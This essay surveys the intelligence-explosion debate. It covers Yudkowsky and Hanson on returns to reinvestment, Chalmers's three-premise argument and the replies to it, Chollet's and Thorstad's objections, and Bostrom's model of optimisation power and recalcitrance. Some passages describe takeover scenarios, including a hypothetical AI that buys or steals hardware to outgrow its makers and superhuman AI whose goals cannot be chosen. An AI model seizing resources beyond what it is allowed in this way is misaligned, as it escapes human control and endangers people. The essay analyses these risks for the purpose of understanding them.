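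Yudkowsky answered that Hanson should measure how fast a process finds better designs, not how many people or wolves result. A wolf that is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy is a better design, yet there may be fewer wolves once it has replaced the old kind. The distinction is fair, but nobody had such a measure for human history, so his view had also lost its historical support. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change of this kind to cause a speedup if earlier ones had not caused the past speedups. Yudkowsky's mechanism gives a reason to expect a speedup but no estimate of its size.

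Yudkowsky came closest to giving a formula in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he told Hanson that adding a recursion is like taking a known curve y = F(t) and rewriting it as dy/dt = F(y). Rewriting the first three curves below this way gives the growth equation with p equal to 1/2, 1 and 2, respectively.

| Progress without feedback | The rewritten equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
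| y = √t | dy/dt = √y | Growth with the square of time |
| y = t | dy/dt = y | Exponential growth |
| y = t² | dy/dt = y² | A finite-time singularity |
| y levels off at a ceiling | dy/dt never exceeds the ceiling | Steady growth at best |

Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs would be stuck in a case like the last row, perhaps for a billion years. But in his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he claimed that any capable process turned on itself should either flatline or go "foom", and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. The formula doesn't support this, because either of the first two rows can run at a human pace, depending on the constant in front. A commenter replied that it was an open question which AIs would gain this kind of recursion at all.

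They also disagreed about what matters most to a mind's intelligence. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture and deep insight. In a post praising Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, Hanson argued that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. When they debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, they still disagreed about how much a few large insights could achieve.

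### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated his side in terms an economist could use. A mind can spend its effort on getting more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which give it more mental effort to spend. The paper asks how large the return is. It describes three cases, which again use k:

- **Below 1, the "fizzle".** Each gain costs exponentially more than the last, so that w units of work return only log w. A thousand units would return 6.908, and reinvesting that would raise the return to 6.915, where it stays.
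- **Slightly above 1, the "combustion".** AIs gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy, which ends up doubling in a month to a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- **Far above 1, with short rounds, the "explosion".** One AI rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, and then designs molecular machinery to build better hardware still, without waiting for a chip factory.

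The explosion case combines several uncertain claims. An AI could be excellent at improving its own software and still need years of failed experiments to develop molecular machinery. Yudkowsky warned that the scenarios required many extra assumptions, and this one requires the most.

The paper's main evidence against a fizzle is human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*. If selection pressure was about constant throughout, each step up in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection than the last. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky had noted that the human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, yet the two species differ enormously in what they can do.

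This makes steeply diminishing returns less likely up to at least the human level, but it is weaker evidence about what happens beyond that. As with Good's argument from evolution, what was hard for natural selection need not be hard for an engineer. People can also study only a line of descent that did reach human intelligence, a bias that Yudkowsky discussed in a section of the paper. And much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from language and accumulated culture instead of better brains. If so, the human example fits Hanson's account at least as well as Yudkowsky's, because culture grows through sharing.

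How quickly chess programs improve with computing power depends on the scale used to measure their skill. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a program's rating, a fairly typical figure, then ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computing power, add 600 points. On the rating scale, this looks like the fizzle, since exponential growth in computing power brings steady gains. But 600 points also multiply the program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 32, which is the square root of the increase in computing power. Neither measure gives the return on reinvestment, because chess programs do not write better chess programs.

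Hardware is the clearest example of long, rapid progress by human minds that did not change. Engineers who thought a thousand times faster would very likely improve chips faster too. It is harder to say how much faster, because the rising labour needs and factory delays that weaken Solomonoff's model also apply here.

Yudkowsky proposed a research programme to get past this kind of argument. Each side would write down its curves for the return on investment and state which historical facts would refute them, and everyone could then discard the curves that failed. He wanted researchers to pick questions that were both important and answerable, and did not think the date of an intelligence explosion was one of them. The paper poses this problem without solving it. The estimates of the returns to research effort that Chan and colleagues cite are probably the closest to what he asked for. They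 come from growth economics, the field Hanson had told him to use.

### The two positions in 2026

Neither man foresaw how companies would build capable AI. Hanson guessed that emulations of human brains would come first, in two to six decades. Yudkowsky expected a project to write a seed AI, largely by understanding intelligence. The leading companies instead train large neural networks. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, lists this design among those for which self-improvement would be harder. A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* came closer than either man, suggesting that a working AI's code would be fairly short and already efficient, and that the mind itself would come from self-learning. Such an AI can't change much about itself by editing its code, so it has to train again or train a successor, which takes months and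 many chips.

Much of the progress has come from more chips and more data, and the rest from better methods. This need for scale counts against the idea of a small team working in secret, because a large training run depends on investors, chip makers and power companies. Hanson was also right that a capable system needs to know an enormous amount, although today's models learn it from text instead of having people enter it by hand. But one remark in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter has held up very well. He wrote that better hardware reduces how much people need to understand to build an AI, and he feared that they would succeed by combining techniques they poorly understood.

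The evidence on how much a simple design can do leans towards Yudkowsky. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and within days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his view. Hanson replied, reasonably, that one board game is little evidence about general intelligence. Since then the same broad method has produced systems that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. These are harder to reconcile with Hanson's picture of many separate tools that firms trade with one another.

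Hanson's view of how local the change would be has held up much better than Yudkowsky's so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength. The factors Hanson listed explain this quite well, since researchers publish and change employers, the companies use similar methods, and everyone can study a rival's product once it is on sale. But the cost of training keeps the number of leaders small, so capability isn't shared quite as broadly as he described. A short lead could also come to matter much more if progress sped up. A company three months ahead is 19% more capable than its rivals if capability doubles every year, but would be about 90 times as capable if it doubled every two weeks.

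The event that Yudkowsky and Hanson gave odds on in 2008 now looks less likely than it did then. AI systems already do valuable work and governments are watching them, so an AI could hardly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Yudkowsky's prediction of "flatline or foom" has also held up poorly, since AI has been speeding up AI research for some time without either result. He could answer that people still direct the work, so the feedback loop isn't closed, and that the radiation from Fermi's pile also rose and levelled off several times before the pile went critical. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues fits that answer, since it puts the feedback below the critical level but rising. Hanson's forecast is also untested, because the world economy is nowhere near doubling in a month.

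Yudkowsky has since put less emphasis on speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them and so cannot choose what a superhuman one would want. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a University of Texas teaching page, they say companies continue regardless because of incentives and because people find it hard to believe in a disaster even after it has begun. The book's main argument does not depend on a takeoff within hours or a single project far in the lead, so Yudkowsky could have been wrong in 2008 about both speed and locality and still be right about the danger.

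## David Chalmers's 2010 argument and the philosophers' replies

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued mostly in blog posts, and a reader has to collect each man's premises from dozens of them. The philosopher David Chalmers put the case for an intelligence explosion into numbered steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was false. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York led him to write the argument up for an academic audience.

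### The three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument has three premises, each with the proviso "absent defeaters":

1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

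From these it follows that AI++ will arrive before too long, again absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which are deliberately generous periods. He guessed that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, and he would have been surprised to see it before 2040.

In Chalmers's argument, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a ban on AI research and a general loss of interest. If the term covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivial, since superintelligence will obviously arrive unless something prevents it. A discovery that no machine can be more intelligent than a human would refute his argument rather than count as a defeater.

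Chalmers lists limited resources among the defeaters, but admits in a note that one could instead say a designer without enough energy or money never had the capacity. If shortages are defeaters, the conclusion stays true even if self-improving machines run out of chips and stop. The argument is therefore less useful as a forecast than it first seems.

For premise 1, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaved like a human would count as AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had argued that the brain does not work like a computer program. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer program either, and that engineers could exploit whatever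 physical process the brain uses. John Searle had argued that an emulation might lack real understanding. In response, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

Premise 1 is now more plausible than his arguments for it. Companies have made progress toward human-level AI without emulating a brain or repeating evolution. They have used machine learning, which he mentioned as one of several possible routes. He wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, but human-level AI before 2040 would surprise far fewer people now than it would have then.

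Premise 2 requires an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve further. Sexual reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Denying the premise would mean holding that humans are at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or that people's ability to create intelligence ends at exactly the human level, and either would be quite a coincidence.

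Premise 3 formalizes Good's reasoning. Let δ be the amount by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator in intelligence. Each later machine must exceed its creator by at least δ, and enough steps of that size lead to superintelligence. Whether each machine can build the next depends on the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers does not need the thesis to hold for all systems or forever. If δ is 10% and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, it has to hold for only 49 generations of one kind of machine.

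### Why proportionality matters

If every machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence multiplies by 1.1 each generation. Chalmers contrasts this with gains that halve each time. The table below starts from an intelligence of 1 and includes a case between these two, where the nth generation gains 10% divided by n.

| Gain in successive generations | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 | Limit |
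|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, and so on | 2.59 | 117 | 13,781 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If gains halve with each generation, the first three generations bring most of the total improvement. In the middle case, improvement has no limit, but a hundredfold gain would take about 60 billion billion generations. Steadily shrinking gains would therefore be enough to prevent an explosion in practice, so a critic doesn't have to show that intelligence has a ceiling.

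Chalmers combines the 10% gain with Solomonoff's four-year series, in which each machine is also twice as fast as the last, so the rounds get shorter. Ord has since proved that capability reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. With Solomonoff's rounds, the first two rows of the table would meet both conditions, but the bottom row would still stop at 1.21.

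The four-year figure is unrealistic because the 49th machine would have to follow the 48th within a quarter of a microsecond. Chalmers accepts that physics limits the process, and his argument requires only that it happen within decades. If 49 generations were spread over thirty years, each would have just over seven months, enough time for training runs of three months or more.

Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis itself. He suggests that small differences in design ability between people lead to large differences in what they design, since Turing's work led to a computer and an average person's leads to nothing of importance. He also argues that designers are unlikely to get stuck. If intelligence is pictured as height in a landscape, a climber who only steps uphill may end up on a low peak, but a designer who can see a better slope some distance away can leap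 to it. This is a reason to expect that designers can reach higher points, but it gives little indication of how much harder each leap is than the last.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were a real difficulty, but he was inclined to think that the most serious obstacle was defeaters, the reasons people or machines might never use their capacity to build more intelligent successors. He considered lack of motivation the most likely of these. He was less worried that a runaway gain in programming ability would leave other abilities behind, since he suspected that enough of them would rise with it. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not prevent AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first. Vinge had made the same argument about competition in 1993.

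### The symposium of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues to commentaries on the paper. By Chalmers's rough count of the 26 articles, four wholeheartedly predicted a singularity, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it outright. Only three of those seven engaged with his argument in detail. The count is not a survey of opinion, because the editors solicited the contributions.

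Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned the evolutionary support for premise 1. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence would live on one of those planets, so the fact that it happened here is poor evidence that it is easy. Chalmers found this fairly persuasive. He noted, as they had, that octopuses evolved a good deal of intelligence separately, which is some evidence that evolving intelligence is easy, and that the objection doesn't undercut this evidence. But in his clearest concession of the exchange, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

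The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked premise 3 in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers* (2012). He objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit, and that no method is extendible without end. Chalmers answered that he had defined the series so that every step is at least δ, and that he used extendible methods only in premise 2, where a small extension is enough. Both answers are correct, but they don't settle McDermott's question of whether the gains shrink. If they do, the series Chalmers defined doesn't occur. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument.

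His better reply was that even if machines could never have a much higher kind of intelligence than people, they could be faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thought such a being would be at least as far ahead of humans as humans are of dogs, though perhaps not as far as humans are ahead of mice. This answer gives up much of Good's idea and relies instead on something like Solomonoff's growing research community.

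Daniel Dennett's one concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a related objection that is harder to answer. It rejects the "linear model", which places all intelligent beings on a single scale, and predicts that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. The version of Chalmers's argument that avoids the word "intelligence" survives this objection, because it needs only one capacity that amplifies itself. But a great deal then depends on which other abilities rise with that capacity, and the uneven abilities of today's research systems suggest that the link can be weak.

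Jesse Prinz argued that a defeater is predictable. He reasoned that if a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and we are probably living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who would destroy us before we became a threat. Chalmers thought that such beings would have little to fear from us, because they would run millions of simulations at once and mostly collect the statistics afterwards, much as scientists leave programs running overnight. In any case, destruction by the simulators would be a defeater, and the conclusion already makes an exception for those. The conclusion is therefore a weak one, since it would remain true even if everyone died soon.

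Hanson had a different reason for calling the conclusion too weak. He argued that average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so intelligence would eventually reach any level even without AI. Chalmers replied that the time scale matters. Three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, which might yield AI+ but nothing close to an intelligence as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's. Hanson also suggested that cultural growth would speed up, but Chalmers found no argument for this in Hanson's commentary. Hanson had offered one in 2008, based on a series of growth modes, but he expected machine intelligence to start the next mode, so the series hardly supports a speed-up without it.

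Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on proportionality, because he thought the argument might largely depend on it. The best test of it came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who suggested a parallel with Good's paragraph. A superteacher is one whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the brain limits how far the process could go. Chalmers allowed that designing AI may differ from teaching in both respects, but somebody has to show that it does, because the two arguments have the same form.

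### Singularity Hypotheses

Another group of researchers had been preparing a wider collection, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. It followed a conference track on the singularity and "acceleration studies" at a European computing and philosophy meeting in 2009 and another track the next year, both described in the organisers' retrospective, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016). The editors defined a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. The contributors differed widely on these points. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel wrote about machines a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as people. Modis argued that a singularity could not happen. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon surveyed the case for an explosion.

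The editors printed critics' comments beside the chapters they criticised, so Kurzweil's reply to Modis appears with Modis's chapter. This is useful because critics and proponents in this field often publish in different places and can ignore each other. The format was less useful for settling disagreements, because the chapters offered many hypotheses about different quantities, and a good objection to one often has no bearing on the next. Contributors to the journal symposium at least all had the same three premises to attack.

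### Chollet on intelligence and its setting

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human abilities. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular tasks, and that nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone.

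The theorem is true but does not support the conclusion. It averages over every conceivable world, including worlds with no patterns at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with coin flips. If all sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the chance of another is still one half, and no method can learn anything. Laplace's rule of succession instead assumes that the coin has some fixed but unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

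(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives the next toss a 151/227 chance of heads, or about two thirds. It works for a coin with any bias and loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. It misses patterns such as strict alternation, which a person would spot. So some methods are more general than others in any world that has patterns, including the real world, which has many.

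Chollet's point about upbringing is stronger, because a mind does need experience and some kinds take time to collect. But Yudkowsky was right that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had just learned Go in three days without any human games. Symposium commentators who stressed embodiment and culture had already raised versions of Chollet's objection, and Chalmers had answered that designers could give an AI a body and a society of other AIs. That is a fair answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, though a machine that must learn from robots and laboratories will improve more slowly than one that can learn from text.

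Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and mostly they don't. MIRI replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so differences between them show little about what a very different mind could do. Similarly, the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee don't show that humans can't walk on the Moon.

According to Chollet, it took a civilisation to build AI, so no single AI could build a better one. Yudkowsky replied that many brains linked by slow speech don't combine their abilities well, and gave the example of Garry Kasparov, who won a chess game against thousands of people coordinating their moves online. But chess doesn't require laboratories or supply chains, which a civilisation contributes to AI research along with brainpower.

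The essay's discussion of feedback bears most directly on Good's loop. Chollet observed that self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, empires use conquests to make more conquests, and money earns money. In practice, he claimed, such systems improve linearly or along an S-curve, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. His main example was science, where he argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

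Chollet's rule is false in general. Money invested at 5% doubles about every 14 years for as long as the rate lasts, and Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy. These examples refute the rule, but they don't support an explosion, because exponential growth is not a runaway. The replies disagree about science. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent progress had been linear and blamed human bureaucracies, but he did not defend this explanation at any length. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, shared Chollet's doubts about IQ as a source of power but thought science had been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make further progress. For example, quantum physics helps to build computers, which then help physicists. Neither side had a unit for scientific progress, so the dispute was not resolved.

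Yudkowsky guessed that AI progress might go 50 times faster if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could run no new physics or biology experiments. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which implies a speedup factor close to one. Researchers can study this disagreement, and much of the later economic work is about it.

Chollet's claim that AI systems are "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" has held up worst since 2017, because individual models now write software, prove theorems and carry out research. His claim about feedback has held up better. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) develops it, arguing that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in sixty years of trying and that gains in performance depend entirely on resources that people allocate. The sixty years are weak evidence, because Good's loop requires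 a machine as capable as its human designers and none existed. The point about resources has weakened since the paper appeared in December 2025. Anthropic's later figures on automated research indicate that people no longer supply all the research effort, though they still decide how much money and computing power to spend.

### Thorstad on the growth premise

The philosopher David Thorstad took up the question that the symposium had passed over. In a 2022 draft, he called the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis "implausible", but in the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, he called them "undersupported". The later claim is easier to defend and places the burden of proof on proponents. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence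 would then keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude.

He finds two faults in Chalmers's example of Turing. First, it covers only one moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that gains stay proportionate over a long series. Second, it conflates design ability with intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave Chalmers with almost no direct evidence for the proportionality thesis.

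Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent vastly more on that research. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

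This is true, but it doesn't follow that progress would slow down. In an intelligence explosion the machines also supply more research effort each round, so the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. In Thorstad's chip example, productivity fell eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, which means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. In the simplified version of Solomonoff's story, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. Adding 14% to the work each time lengthens the whole process from four years to about four years and eight months, and it still ends in a singularity. Chip-making also needs factories and capital, so this doesn't show that hardware would explode. But it does show that the fishing argument can't count against an intelligence explosion without an estimate of how quickly research gets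 harder.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which a software explosion occurs if and only if the returns to research exceed 1. At returns of 1.2, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by 0.2%, and at 0.8 it lowers the rate by the same amount. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the measurements and finds that returns may be high enough for an explosion, though the evidence is not conclusive.

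Bottlenecks are a better objection. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole process goes only ten times as fast. Thorstad argues that mining, building factories and generating power will not all become thousands of times more efficient overnight, which seems right. But the limit rises if AI keeps taking over more of the slow steps. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition, and robots and power stations may well not meet it. Thorstad's bottlenecks are also a weaker objection to Chalmers's argument than to forecasts, because Chalmers can count most of them as defeaters.

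Thorstad's argument from physical limits is similar. He notes that the best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Nobody in this debate thinks growth can continue forever. The question is how far current machines are from the limits, and those limits differ for transistors and algorithms.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, on tasks from chess and Go to weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This depends partly on the scale, because steady gains in rating correspond to exponential gains in the odds of winning, as with Yudkowsky's chess programs. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure on which performance rises exponentially,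 and wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible one. The length of the research tasks that AI systems complete is now a reasonable candidate, since Chan and colleagues report that it has grown at least a thousandfold since 2023. But spending on computing also rose steeply in those years, so this growth doesn't show that performance keeps pace with its inputs. A task that takes a hundred times as long also need not demand a hundred times the intelligence.

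Thorstad's remaining reason, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, depends on how improbable one initially thinks the claim is. He wrote that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", but AI researchers evidently disagree. In a survey that the Google DeepMind document cites, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Their opinion is weak evidence about the future, but it suggests that the claim is far less extraordinary than perpetual motion.

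The most direct reply came from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. Their *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety but faces much less compelling objections. The bottleneck example suggests why, since a speed-up limited to tenfold rules out infinite growth but would still fit ten years of AI research into one. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position, calling the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable and a short burst of dangerous progress credible. Thorstad aimed his paper at the strong version, so he could be right about that version without having said much about the weak one.

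For the strong version, Davidson and Kirk-Giannini assume that doubling the available computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, and that AI researchers count the same as human ones. A commenter on their draft objected that copies of one AI have the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment in which a laboratory can either duplicate Ava, its best engineer, or hire more people. The copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and work on different problems, while each new hire would on average be less talented than the last. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory". The same objection applies to Solomonoff's ten thousand copied researchers, and no laboratory has yet run enough AI researchers for long enough to settle it.

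## Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence and the dispute over takeoff speed

Chalmers's argument would hold even if decades separated human-level AI from superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, thought the length of that gap mattered a great deal, because people could respond to a takeoff that lasted decades but hardly to one that lasted days, and a short takeoff might leave a single project with no rivals. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he tried to work out whether a short or a long takeoff was more likely.

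### From the 1998 paper to the book

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century. Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^17 operations per second by counting neurons, synapses and signals. Moravec's estimate, scaled up from the retina, was about 10^14. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If Moore's law held, the best machines would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to do so by 2012.

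The hardware arrived when expected, and in a 2005 postscript Bostrom noted that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure. But he knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, which was awkward because he had blamed the field's earlier stagnation on weak hardware. He had also written that backpropagation, a method of training neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, yet today's largest systems depend on it. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

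Only four paragraphs of the 1998 paper deal with what happens after human-level AI. AIs would help to build better AIs, faster chips would speed up their thinking, funding would rise, and one AI could copy another's skills without repeating the training. The book develops all of these points.

Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), an article for general readers, that superintelligence would probably follow "shortly" after human-level machines. *Superintelligence* considers five routes: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. It also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A *quality*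 superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. In 1998 Bostrom had refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a conversation with them. The collective form would include something like them if it worked far better than they do.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's central relation is

dI/dt = O/R

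Here I is the system's intelligence. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by how good that effort is. R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Optimisation power comes from the system, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point where the system contributes more than the other two combined.

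Suppose that outside help stays at 0.5 and that the system contributes effort equal to its intelligence, which starts at 1. The system then supplies two thirds of the effort at the start and more later. If recalcitrance stays at 1,

dI/dt = I + 0.5, so I = 1.5e^t − 0.5

and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence,

dI/dt = (I + 0.5)/I

which starts at 1.5 and sinks towards 1. The system gets ever better at improving itself, but the work gets harder just as fast, so it gains about the same amount in every unit of time. The table includes a case where recalcitrance falls.

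| Recalcitrance | Time from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to I | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.11 | Infinite at t = 0.81 |
| Constant | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.64 | Doubles every 0.69 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 0.74 | 1.71 | 3.68 | Gains 1 per unit of time |

The system is past the crossover in every row, so the crossover alone doesn't bring an explosion.

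Bostrom's illustration assumes falling recalcitrance. He supposes that constant outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of chips and software together. This implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. At the crossover, when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the equation gives infinite capability after 18 months. Most of that speed comes from the continuing fall in recalcitrance; if it stopped falling at the crossover, a thousandfold gain would take more than 13 years.

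The effort behind Moore's law was not constant, and Bostrom himself had noted in 1998 that spending on chip research kept growing. In the chip figures that Thorstad used, each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. Correcting for this lowers the growth exponent after the crossover only from 2 to about 1.8. Growth would still reach a finite-time singularity if intelligence kept pace with the number of transistors, though Thorstad doubted that it would.

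The crossover may also be a long way off. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, gives an example in *Superintelligence 6*. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time and their next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. For the feedback to matter, Google would have to supply nearly everything its staff rely on.

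### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely but didn't rule out a slow one. He based this view partly on his expectation that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, would drop around the human level.

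Bostrom described several ways a takeoff could be fast. Programmers might lack a single key insight, so that the AI leaps past the human level when they find it. An AI might also combine specialised tricks with general reasoning. Improving the reasoning would make no visible difference while it was worse than the tricks, but once it was better, the whole system would suddenly start improving as fast as its reasoning did. Bostrom also imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at computer speed, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Finally, a project whose program ran on a personal computer could buy thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, though one whose program already filled a supercomputer could not.

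Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are mostly analogies and imagined cases, and Grace found them weak. She asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. She was right about this, as developers trained language models on vast amounts of online text while the models were still far below expert level. She also pointed out that one could tell the story of the missing insight about any project, and that the example of the AI with two parts shows how progress can stay hidden but doesn't explain why it should be easy.

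Grace also doubted that optimisation power would rise enough. Bostrom expected a promising AI to attract money and researchers. To test whether such attention speeds up progress, she looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose sharply around 1980. The measures of technical progress she found changed surprisingly little in response. She examined only one technology, but Bostrom had no data on this point.

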